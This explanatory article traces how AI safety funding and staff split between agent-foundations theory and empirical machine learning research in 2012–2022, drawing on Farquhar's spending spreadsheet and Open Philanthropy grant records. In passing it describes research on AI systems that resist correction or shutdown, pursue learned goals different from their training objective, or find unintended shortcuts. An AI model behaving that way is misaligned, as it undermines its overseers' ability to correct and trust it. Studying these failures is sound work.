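# How early AI safety funding and researchers divided between theory and empirical work, 2012–2022

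## The two kinds of research and the ways of counting them

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Technical safety research tries to make AI systems safe by design or training; the rest of the field works on strategy, governance, ethics and outreach. Around 2012 the field consisted of little more than two small institutes. By 2022 it employed several hundred people, and most of its technical work had moved from mathematics about idealised agents to experiments on machine learning systems. Several people have estimated the split between these two kinds of technical work, and one estimate can be several times another for the same year.

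A few organisations appear in all the figures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, ran the main programme of mathematical research on idealised agents. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied large risks to humanity, including those from AI. Two AI companies, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, each set up a safety team among their machine learning researchers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how machines can learn what people want. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, became the field's largest philanthropic funder.

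### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on idealised agents that makes little reference to existing AI systems. The name comes from a research agenda that MIRI released in December 2014, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which sets out six topics. Four concern how a highly reliable agent would reason: how it can model a world that contains the agent itself, what makes a decision good, how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and how to judge a successor more intelligent than itself. The fifth is corrigibility, which means that an agent has no incentive to resist correction or shutdown. The sixth is value learning, which means getting an agent to learn what its operators care about.

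Soares and Fallenstein argued for theory because testing has limits. They cited an experiment in which Bird and Layzell had a genetic algorithm design an oscillator. The algorithm instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, a solution it could not have found on a simulated board with only the relevant features. A system smarter than its designers would find stranger shortcuts, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of why a system should behave well outside the test environment. They compared the task to computer chess. Nobody can build the full tree of possible games, but Claude Shannon's description of chess in terms of trees and backtracking let later programmers say what their practical shortcuts were approximating. They also granted that half of the job, explaining why a particular practical system solves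 the abstract problem, would have to wait until such systems existed.

A good example of theoretical work is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about an unseen coin toss but does badly with uncertainty about a calculation nobody has carried out. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, for example, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any arithmetic.

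Garrabrant and colleagues replaced perfect consistency with a weaker demand, which they explained by analogy to a stock market. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement, so 50 cents means 50%. Traders buy and sell while a slow process of deduction proves theorems. The reasoner meets the demand if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this demand and proves theorems about any reasoner that does. For example, the reasoner's probability that a distant decimal digit is 7 settles near 10% if no efficient method predicts the digits. Its beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it can hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without the usual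 paradoxes of self-reference. Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes computing resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

### Empirical machine learning safety

Researchers in empirical machine learning safety train, test or inspect actual machine learning systems. One example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Somebody has to specify that reward, but nobody knows how to do so for a task such as scrambling an egg. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, had the system learn the reward from people's judgments instead.

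Their method runs three processes at once. The agent acts in its environment and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the reward that a neural network predicts. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip. The network then adjusts its predictions to fit those choices. If R1 and R2 are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)). Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

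Christiano and colleagues tested this on Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks. Contractors spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task, at three to five seconds per comparison, and judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. From this feedback, the agent learned most of the tasks without seeing the true reward. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no ready-made reward function. Some of the findings could only have come from running the system. For example, the researchers chose which clips to show by looking for pairs on which several copies of the reward network disagreed, which seemed sensible but made performance worse on some tasks.

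### Takeoff

People may prefer theory or experiment because of their views about takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last days to months, usually within one project and with little warning from earlier systems. A slow takeoff, which some writers call continuous or gradual, would take years, and somewhat weaker systems would transform the world before the strongest arrived. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may doubt that lessons from today's systems will apply to the dangerous ones, or that there will be time to learn from mistakes, and so may want the theory finished in advance. Experiments on earlier systems are more attractive to someone who expects a slow takeoff, because they can hope that the dangerous systems will resemble those earlier ones.

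The inference doesn't necessarily hold in either direction. Only a footnote in the 2014 agenda mentions the "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to improve itself might set off a runaway feedback loop. The argument about the limits of testing doesn't depend on that idea.

### Work that fits neither label

A good deal of safety research resembles neither *Logical Induction* nor the backflip experiment. The theory of value learning is the clearest example. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats value learning as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same payoff, where only the human knows what the payoff depends on. In one of its examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips,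 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.51 and that the robot begins by treating all values of θ as equally likely. A human acting alone would make two paperclips, because they are worth slightly more. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes only that θ is above one half, estimates it at 0.75, the average of the remaining values, and makes 90 paperclips, for a total value of about 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that the two are worth about the same, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that the best action for a human working alone can be a poor way to teach the robot, and they added a small simulated test of a robot navigating a grid.

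"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) is mostly definitions and theorems, but its subject is how a learning system gets its goals from people. Christiano and colleagues noted a year later that their own experiment could count as an instance of the game the paper defines, with the human limited to stating preferences. The paper fits most naturally in a third category, theoretical work outside agent foundations, which covers conceptual or mathematical safety research about machine learning systems. Anyone who defines agent foundations by the 2014 agenda would put the paper there instead, because value learning is one of the agenda's six topics.

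Formal verification is also hard to classify, because it uses mathematical proofs, as theory does, but can apply them to real programs to show that they meet their specifications. Soares and Fallenstein considered it crucial for very reliable software but left it off their agenda because an active research community already worked on it.

Some conceptual work concerns the goals that machine learning systems pick up in training. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. To illustrate the danger, they imagined an agent that learns to find the doors in a maze, where every door in training is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent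 might go to the doors or to the red objects, because training gave it no reason to prefer one goal over the other. The argument concerns neural networks throughout, but it relies on definitions and examples.

Experimenters took up the same question soon afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) claims the first empirical demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. The 2019 and 2021 papers would therefore be grouped together in a count by topic but not in a count by method.

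Informal argument makes up much of the remainder. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), for instance, points out that giving an agent a better model of its environment may make matters worse if its goal is wrong, because it will plan more competently towards that goal. In many posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for publishing and discussing safety research, researchers reason about neural networks in this way without running any. If research is split only into "theory" and "empirical", most of these posts would be counted as theory, although they have little in common with *Logical Induction*.

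### Three choices behind every estimate

Anyone estimating the balance has to choose a unit. Counting dollars gives extra weight to experiments that need computing power and well-paid engineers. Regranting, where one funder passes a grant on through another, can also cause the same dollar to be counted twice. People are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year or the same amount split among several people. But some researchers move between theory and experiments. Paul Christiano, for example, wrote a MIRI technical report on reasoning about unproven mathematics in 2014, three years before the backflip experiment.

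Counting publications favours researchers who often write short pieces. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues gathered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints. Most of the posts had one author or a small team, while a few of the preprints had more than 60 authors. A simple count gives a post by one person the same weight as a paper by 60.

The second choice is what counts as theory. Kirchner and colleagues used software to sort the articles into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and opening text, then named the clusters. They described three of the five as theoretical, including the one on AI governance, but named only one "alignment foundations". They acknowledged that the number of clusters was partly subjective and that similar wording doesn't imply similar methods. Labelling whole organisations is quicker than labelling articles,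 but less precise. For example, an estimate that counts all of MIRI's work as agent foundations would include the 2019 paper on learned goals, which MIRI supported and which Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, wrote with four others.

The last choice is what to count as the whole field. Including governance and strategy, or work from neighbouring fields such as verification, makes the total larger and the share of each kind of technical work smaller. People in those neighbouring fields may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers.

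A hypothetical field of 30 people shows how much these choices matter. Six work on agent foundations, six on other theory, eight on experiments and ten on governance. Each experimenter costs $300,000 a year and everyone else $100,000. Each theorist writes four pieces a year, each experimenter one and each governance researcher two.

| What counts as theory | What counts as the field | Share of people | Share of dollars | Share of publications |
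|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations only | Everyone | 20% | 13% | 32% |
| Agent foundations only | Technical research only | 30% | 17% | 43% |
| All theory | Everyone | 40% | 26% | 63% |
| All theory | Technical research only | 60% | 33% | 86% |

A headcount of the same 30 people can give a share of 20% or 60%, depending on the definitions used. Changing the unit too widens the range to between 13% and 86%. The second row of the table shows the agent foundations share, defined as agent foundations work as a fraction of technical safety research. Even with both definitions fixed, this share ranges from 17% to 43%, so the figure means little without its unit and year.

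## Spending from 2014 to 2017, line by line

In February 2017, Sebastian Farquhar estimated how much the AI safety field had spent in each of the three previous years. Farquhar worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that studies how people can do the most good with their money and time. His estimate, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), appeared on the charity's blog and on the website of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. He sorted the spending into technical research, strategy, ethics, outreach and rationality training, but did not split technical research between theory and machine learning. His published spreadsheet has a line for each project, so readers can calculate a rough split.

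### How Farquhar made the estimate

Farquhar counted projects that described themselves as AI safety work, along with others that people in the field pointed out to him. If an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the fraction from its mix of projects. He left out near-term AI policy and general computer science on topics such as verification, even where it might be relevant. A broader count would have given a larger total and made MIRI a smaller part of it.

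He tried to record money when people spent it, which could be long after a funder announced it. For MIRI he could use published budgets. Apart from one outside grant, he lists MIRI's technical work in 2016 at $1.75m, the same figure he gives for its whole budget. The technical figure therefore seems to include administration and outreach as well as research.

The companies published no such budgets. Farquhar asked some of their researchers, and some people elsewhere, how much time went into safety. He then assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. The $450,000 he assigned to OpenAI in 2016 represents one and a half full-time researchers, and the $150,000 for Google Brain, then a separate AI group at Google, represents half of one. Farquhar called these estimates very rough. He also warned that a researcher who moved from a lightly funded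 non-profit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much in his model, and that this increase might be a poor measure of the change in their output.

Most of the university money came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, which awarded a round of AI safety grants in 2015. Farquhar assumed that the recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. The delay allows for the months that universities take to process grants.

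These methods gave totals of $1.75m for 2014, $3.28m for 2015 and $6.56m for 2016. The 2014 figure consists of $0.95m at MIRI and $0.80m at the Future of Humanity Institute. Farquhar wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes by 2016, although his spreadsheet has only 45 lines and some organisations have several.

Farquhar's post gives two forecasts for total spending in 2017, $10.5m in a chart and $9.09m in the table. Later writers usually quote about $9m. Most of the difference is due to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills and began inside MIRI. CFAR's accounts weren't available, so Farquhar left its 2017 spending blank in the table but assumed $1m for the charts. The remaining difference of about $0.4m is unexplained. The discrepancy doesn't affect his forecast of $5.66m for technical research.

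### MIRI's share of technical spending

The table below is calculated from Farquhar's spreadsheet. It uses MIRI's lines as a stand-in for agent foundations. The second row adds up the lines for DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Farquhar tagged "Technical Deep RL" (reinforcement learning with neural networks).

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
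| MIRI | $0.95m | $1.65m | $1.84m | $2.08m |
| "Technical Deep RL" | 0 | $0.70m | $1.65m | $2.60m |
| Other technical research | 0 | 0 | $1.17m | $0.98m |
| All technical research | $0.95m | $2.35m | $4.66m | $5.66m |
| MIRI's share | 100% | 70% | 39% | 37% |
| "Technical Deep RL" share | 0% | 30% | 35% | 46% |
| Other share | 0% | 0% | 25% | 17% |

MIRI's share fell by more than half between 2014 and 2016, although its spending nearly doubled. Annual technical spending rose by $3.71m over those two years, with companies accounting for $1.60m of the increase, universities for $1.22m and MIRI for $0.89m. So theory's share fell because other spending grew faster, not because its funding was cut. MIRI continued to grow after 2017. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) gives yearly expenses of $5.4m to $7.7m for 2019–2023.

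MIRI's own reports from the time show that it was expanding. Its *2014 review* (2015) records $1,237,557 in contributions. In *2015 in review* (2016), Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, reported that contributions had risen 28% to $1,584,109 and that the core research team had grown from three people to six. MIRI also started paying its research associates, who worked on its problems from other institutions and had mostly been unpaid. Bourgon attributed the expansion to the response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to FLI's first conference on AI. The same interest brought in the FLI grants, so it helped both to increase funding for theory and to reduce theory's share of the total.

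MIRI's share also depends on which spending is counted. Of all the spending in Farquhar's table, including strategy and outreach, MIRI accounts for 54% in 2014, 50% in 2015, 28% in 2016 and a forecast 23% in 2017.

The 100% for 2014 partly reflects Farquhar's categories. He counted the whole Future of Humanity Institute as strategy, though he noted that it did a limited amount of technical work. If a tenth of the institute's budget had been technical, MIRI's share would have been 92%. MIRI also did not spend all of its money on technical research. In 2014 it released 14 technical papers and reports, along with 15 strategic analyses, five papers on strategy and 54 interviews with experts.

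The "Technical Deep RL" tag is no more exact as a label for experiments. The spreadsheet's explanation of DeepMind's figures mentions "LO and 3 new hires". The initials fit Laurent Orseau, a DeepMind researcher who wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Stuart Armstrong. That paper deals theoretically with agents that don't learn to resist interruption, and Bourgon lists it among MIRI's research on corrigibility. If DeepMind's $0.40m for 2015 paid mainly for theory, the deep reinforcement learning share that year falls from 30% to 13%. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is another doubtful case because Berkeley researchers also produced theory, such as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

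### The 2015 Future of Life Institute grants

Nearly all of the "other technical research" in the table comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) grants. After FLI's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Elon Musk pledged $10m for research on keeping AI beneficial. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 300 researchers requested a total of $105m. FLI announced 37 awards in July 2015. Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6m, and Open Philanthropy added $1.186m so that the reviewers could fund all the proposals they considered strongest.

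The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published different totals for the round, $7.1m in its annual report and $6.5m in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later web page. The individual awards in the annual report add up to $6.70m. The $7.1m figure may come from the $7.19m that the two funders made available. Adding Open Philanthropy's $1.186m to the full FLI total counts that money twice.

Thirty-two research projects received $4.76m of the $6.70m. A strategy centre under Bostrom at Oxford received $1.5m, and four conferences and educational programmes shared the remaining $0.45m. Farquhar classed 21 of the research projects as technical, which together received $3.41m.

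Only two of the 21 clearly belong to agent foundations. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 to build simple models of corrigible agents and to study cooperation between agents and agents that are part of their own environment. Ramana Kumar at the University of Cambridge received $36,750 to work with Fallenstein on self-reference, in particular on how an agent can modify itself safely. The agent should make a change only if it can trust the modified version, which may justify its actions by mathematical proof. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent proof system of sufficient strength can't prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent one could "prove" that any action is safe. The agent therefore has trouble showing that actions its successor has proved safe really are safe. Researchers had suggested some ways around this on paper, and Kumar proposed to implement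 them in proof-checking software.

Together, these two grants make up 8% of the technical money. A looser definition of theory gives a much larger figure. The project summaries in Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describe six more technical projects that relied mainly on proofs, formal models or conceptual analysis:

- Alex Aiken at Stanford planned formal proofs that inference software obeys the laws of probability ($100,813).
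- André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon worked on verification for systems such as cars and aircraft ($200,000).
- Stefano Ermon at Stanford wanted guarantees on the accuracy of probabilistic reasoning ($250,000).
- Paul Christiano studied systems that act as a human overseer would have chosen ($50,000).
- Adrian Weller at Cambridge examined whether AI agents could police one another ($50,000).
- Francesca Rossi at the University of Padova adapted logic-based methods to ethical constraints on group decisions ($275,000).

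With these included, eight of the 21 technical projects count as theoretical, and they received 36% of the money. This classification is a judgment based on short summaries, and several of the projects also involved building software. The calculation excludes two of the more mathematical grants because Farquhar put them under strategy. David Parkes at Harvard applied the economic theory of mechanism design to groups of AI systems, and Bart Selman at Cornell used computational complexity theory to study how quickly AI might move beyond human level.

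Only some of the remaining projects were experiments on neural networks. Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech, for example, proposed to predict when an image-recognition network would be wrong. But Open Philanthropy thought deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suggested that some strong groups may have withdrawn because FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The 25% "other" share in 2016 is therefore a mixture, and adding it to the deep reinforcement learning share would overstate the share for empirical machine learning safety.

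One of the winners, Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, argued against the kind of theory that MIRI favoured. He said that proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions about the world and run into the same problems of self-reference that Kumar wanted to study. He proposed systems that do without such proofs, making small, reversible changes to themselves and keeping only those that experience supports. FLI gave him $196,650 in the same round that funded Kumar's work.

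### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Changing Farquhar's assumptions alters the shares a good deal. The next table recalculates the theory share under several alternatives.

| Assumption | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's figures, with MIRI as theory | 100% | 70% | 39% | 37% |
| Industry researchers cost $150,000 each | 100% | 83% | 48% | 45% |
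| FLI spending begins a year earlier | 100% | 48% | 41% | 37% |
| Verification and value-loading grants count as theory | 100% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| Those grants count as theory and industry costs are halved | 100% | 83% | 61% | 55% |
| A quarter of MIRI's spending from 2016 is on machine learning | 100% | 70% | 30% | 28% |
| Half of MIRI's spending from 2016 is on machine learning | 100% | 70% | 20% | 18% |

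**Industry costs.** Halving the cost per company researcher raises MIRI's 2016 share from 39% to 48%. That is probably too large a correction, because Farquhar's figure of $300,000 per company researcher, including overheads and computing, isn't much higher than MIRI's own spending per researcher. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, so its $1.75m budget comes to $250,000 per fellow, including other staff's salaries and rent.

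Farquhar's estimates of the amount of work are easier to doubt. The $1m for DeepMind in 2016 would pay for more than three researchers for the whole year, but he noted that most of the new people arrived at the very end of it. If DeepMind's spending had stayed at its 2015 level of $0.40m, MIRI's share in 2016 would have been 45%. OpenAI's $150,000 for 2015 has a similar problem, since the company was only founded that December. Without that money, MIRI's share for 2015 rises from 70% to 75%.

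There is good evidence that Future of Life Institute (FLI) grantees began work before 2016. FLI expected most projects to start by September 2015, and Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote in April 2017 that they had been running for a year and a half. FLI spent $2.9m in 2015, 89% of it on research grants, so it paid out about $2.6m, or 38% of the awards, that year. Farquhar assumed no spending in 2015. Bourgon reported that MIRI received $166,943 from FLI that year.

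Moving Farquhar's whole schedule forward by a year cuts MIRI's share in 2015 to 48% but leaves its 2016 share almost unchanged, at 41%. This is an extreme case because a project that starts in September can do only four months of work by December. The true figure for 2015 is probably between 48% and 70%. MIRI's share may therefore have started falling earlier, and fallen more gradually, than Farquhar's figures suggest.

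**Grants that could count as theory.** Farquhar tagged seven of the technical FLI grants "value loading", meaning ways to give AI systems human values, and three others concern verification. These ten grants total $0.51m in 2016. Counting them all as theory raises the theory share to 50%. Adding the grants to Russell and Christiano raises it to 54%. Farquhar tagged those only "technical", but Open Philanthropy described both as approaches to value learning.

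These figures are upper limits because some projects counted as theory also planned empirical work. Owain Evans at Oxford, for example, received a value-loading grant to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, even when they procrastinate or plan badly, and he intended to test his algorithms on real data. Except for Kumar's grant, reclassifying these projects would change only the overall theory share, leaving the agent foundations share at about 40%.

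**MIRI's machine learning agenda.** In 2016 MIRI adopted a second research programme, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, led by Jessica Taylor. Bourgon wrote that error tolerance and the specification of values would get more attention under this programme, but he gave no figures for its staff or budget, so the last two rows of the table are guesses. The programme was still new in the middle of 2016. If half of the researchers worked on it for half of the year, it would account for a quarter of MIRI's spending, and the agent foundations share for 2016 would be 30%. Work that Taylor's group did on paper would still count as theory, though not as agent foundations, so theory's total share would fall less.

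Farquhar's spreadsheet adds $0.09m from the FLI grant to MIRI's 2016 budget of $1.75m. If that budget already included the grant, he counted it twice, but removing the duplicate would lower MIRI's share by only one percentage point.

The theory share falls between 2014 and 2016 under every assumption in the table, but its level in 2016 could be anywhere from 20% to 61%. The finding that theory spending wasn't cut is also fairly robust. Agent foundations spending comes out lower in 2016 than in 2014 only if nearly half of MIRI's 2016 money went to something else and its whole 2014 budget is counted as agent foundations, even though some of that budget was spent on other things.

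### The years before 2014

Farquhar's figures start in 2014. MIRI's published accounts go back further, but they show income more clearly than spending and don't separate research from outreach and events.

Until early 2013, MIRI was called the Singularity Institute, and research was only one of its activities. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) recorded the institute's main costs in a conversation with its staff. Four full-time employees earned a total of about $226,000 a year, including $80,000 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that made a small profit. The staff described attracting interest in their work as preparation for building a team to research "Friendly AI", the institute's term for advanced AI that is safe and beneficial.

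The change began at the end of 2012, when Singularity University bought the Summit. The Singularity Institute told donors in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, and that this fund could not be used for daily operations. CFAR became a separate organisation at about the same time. MIRI explained in *2013 in Review* (2014) that its 2013 income is hard to compare with earlier years because its earlier accounts included some of CFAR's donations and expenses, and because some supporters had bought Summit tickets instead of donating.

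The published figures give only a range for MIRI's income in 2013. MIRI reported raising slightly more in 2013 than in 2014 because of a single large donation from the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Bourgon later put McCaleb's gifts at $526,316 in 2013 and $104,822 in 2014. Excluding his gifts, fundraising grew slightly from 2013 to 2014. Total contributions in 2013 must then have been between $1.24m and $1.66m, and "slightly more" suggests the lower end. The range is approximate because accounting methods changed during 2014.

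Only part of that income can have paid for agent foundations in the same year. MIRI began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher, who would have cost about $250,000 a year at the 2016 rate per research fellow. The 2013 research workshops would add to that figure. This rough calculation suggests that spending on agent foundations grew much faster than MIRI's total budget between 2013 and 2016, as the organisation moved money and staff time from outreach to research.

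Farquhar's method would put the agent foundations share of technical spending at or near 100% for 2012 and 2013, since he named no other group with a substantial technical programme even in 2014. But all technical spending in those two years may have covered little more than one researcher's costs and a few workshops.

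## Grant records from 2015 to 2022

Farquhar's estimate ends with a forecast for 2017. For later years, the most detailed public evidence on funding is the grant lists that large funders publish. Open Philanthropy's list covers the largest sums before 2023. Each entry gives a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, and many grants also have their own page stating their purpose.

### What the records leave out

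Grant databases don't include safety research that companies fund from their own budgets, such as the work of DeepMind's safety team. They also leave out unsuccessful applicants, so if theorists received little money, one can't tell from the records whether funders turned them down or few of them applied.

Many of the largest grants were for general support, which recipients could spend on any of their work. The entries for these grants list the exact amount but not how much went to research or, within research, to theory.

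The recipient named in a grant record also may not be the one who used the money. Open Philanthropy's contribution to the 2015 Future of Life Institute (FLI) grants is a single entry for FLI, although the money went on to researchers elsewhere. MIRI sometimes passed on money too, including to AI Impacts, the strategy project whose website carried Farquhar's estimate. Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $100,000 through MIRI in 2018 and another $50,000 later. According to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts*, a page on a website that collects grant records, Jed McCaleb sent a further $82,000 through MIRI in 2021. Counting every payment to MIRI as theory funding would therefore overstate the total for theory.

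Searching by focus area can miss relevant grants. For example, a search for AI grants omits four general support grants to FLI, worth $550,000 in total, because Open Philanthropy filed them under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Dates are a larger problem, because they show when a grant was awarded, and the recipient may spend the money over the next five years.

### MIRI and the machine learning groups

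Open Philanthropy made four general support grants to MIRI between 2015 and 2022, worth $14.6m in total:

- August 2016: $500,000
- October 2017: $3,750,000 over three years
- February 2019: $2,652,500 over two years
- February 2020: $7,703,750

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* gives the date of the first grant. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplies most of the money that Open Philanthropy grants. Open Philanthropy made the first grant despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda, and it described the 2017 grant as a renewal and increase. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2019)* mentions an addition to the 2019 award in November 2019, which the listed amount probably includes.

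For 2020, Open Philanthropy lists $7,703,750, but Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750. The most likely explanation is that Good Ventures lists only its own contribution and another donor supplied the remaining $1.46m. Using the lower figure would reduce MIRI's total to $13.1m. The total excludes a separate grant, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, which paid for a training scheme rather than research.

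The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was the largest university recipient among the machine learning groups. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave it $5,555,550 over five years, and renewed the grant in 2021 with $11,955,246 over another five. CHAI also benefited from grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that hires staff to help university groups. These included $403,890 in 2017, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, and $705,000 in 2019, listed in Good Ventures' records.

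Open Philanthropy also funded fellowships for doctoral students in machine learning, spending between $1m and $2.3m on each year's class. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* lists $1.5m for the computer scientist Percy Liang. Ought, a non-profit that studied how to split hard questions into parts that people could answer separately, received $525,000 in 2018 and, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, $1m in 2019. Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit that runs safety experiments on language models, received $9.4m in 2021 and $10.7m in 2022.

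The next table sets these grants against MIRI's, by year of award.

| | MIRI | Machine learning groups | Main machine learning recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.50m | $5.56m | CHAI |
| 2017 | $3.75m | $30.40m | OpenAI ($30m), support for CHAI |
| 2018 | 0 | $1.77m | Fellowships, Ought |
| 2019 | $2.65m | $4.23m | Fellowships, Ought, CHAI |
| 2020 | $7.70m | $2.30m | Fellowships |
| 2021 | 0 | $23.86m | CHAI, Redwood, Stanford, fellowships |
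| 2022 | 0 | $28.13m | Deep learning projects, Redwood, fellowships, support for CHAI |
| Total | $14.61m | $96.24m | |

If we again count MIRI's grants as agent foundations funding, its share over the seven years is 13%, or 18% without the OpenAI grant. Both figures are probably too high because the table leaves out many smaller machine learning grants. In 2022, for example, Northeastern University received $562,128 to study the inner workings of large language models, and Carnegie Mellon University received $343,235 for research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. CHAI's theoretical work was mostly outside agent foundations, so it doesn't affect this share.

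The shares for single years are much less useful, because much of their variation comes from the timing of awards. MIRI's share of the grants in the table is 8% in 2016, 77% in 2020, and zero in 2018, 2021 and 2022. CHAI's 2016 grant works out at $1.11m a year. If MIRI's $500,000 grant in 2016 was for a single year, MIRI received 31% of the annual funding from the two grants, rather than 8%. That is much closer to the 39% of technical spending in 2016 that Farquhar's spreadsheet gives for MIRI.

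Up to 2020, MIRI received $14.6m from Open Philanthropy, about as much as the $14.3m that went to all the machine learning groups in the table apart from OpenAI. In 2021 and 2022 those groups received $52m and MIRI received no new general support, a change too large to be an accident of timing. But MIRI received large gifts from other donors in 2021. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave about $4m, and an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6m, which together came to more than Open Philanthropy's four grants combined. Spending on theory may therefore have been substantial even when one funder's records show none.

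### A suspicious total for 2016

One attempt to add up grants across the field is a dataset its compiler posted in 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion forum used by many AI safety researchers. It lists $6.56m in Open Philanthropy funding for technical safety in 2016, the same figure as Farquhar's total for the whole field that year, which includes strategy and outreach. This looks like a copying error, since one funder's technical grants would not normally equal the whole field's spending.

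Open Philanthropy's own records suggest that the match is a coincidence. The 2016 grants to CHAI and MIRI total $6.06m. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article that the Lifeboat Foundation (2016) reposted that October, put Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk up to then at around $7.5m. The records show only one of those grants from 2015, the $1,186,000 in Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. Subtracting it leaves about $6.3m for 2016, with almost three months of the year left. AI Impacts then received a grant in December, so a year-end total of $6.56m is quite plausible.

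The 2015 figure also suggests that the dataset was not copied from Farquhar. It is $1.19m, which matches the FLI grant, while Farquhar's total for that year is $3.28m. Someone copying from Farquhar would probably have copied both years.

The two figures for 2016 also measure different things. Farquhar tried to count money spent during the year, while most of Open Philanthropy's $6.56m was for CHAI to spend over five years. The dataset's label is still slightly wrong, because the total seems to cover all grants on AI risk, and at least part of the $0.5m that didn't go to CHAI or MIRI paid for strategy.

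### The OpenAI grant

The dataset gives a total of $43.2m for 2017, more than six times the figure for 2016. Most of the increase came from one grant, which Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended in March 2017 and which gave OpenAI $30m in general support over three years, at $10m a year. Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that this grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants up to then combined. The totals for 2015 and 2016 support this, since they add up to only $7.75m.

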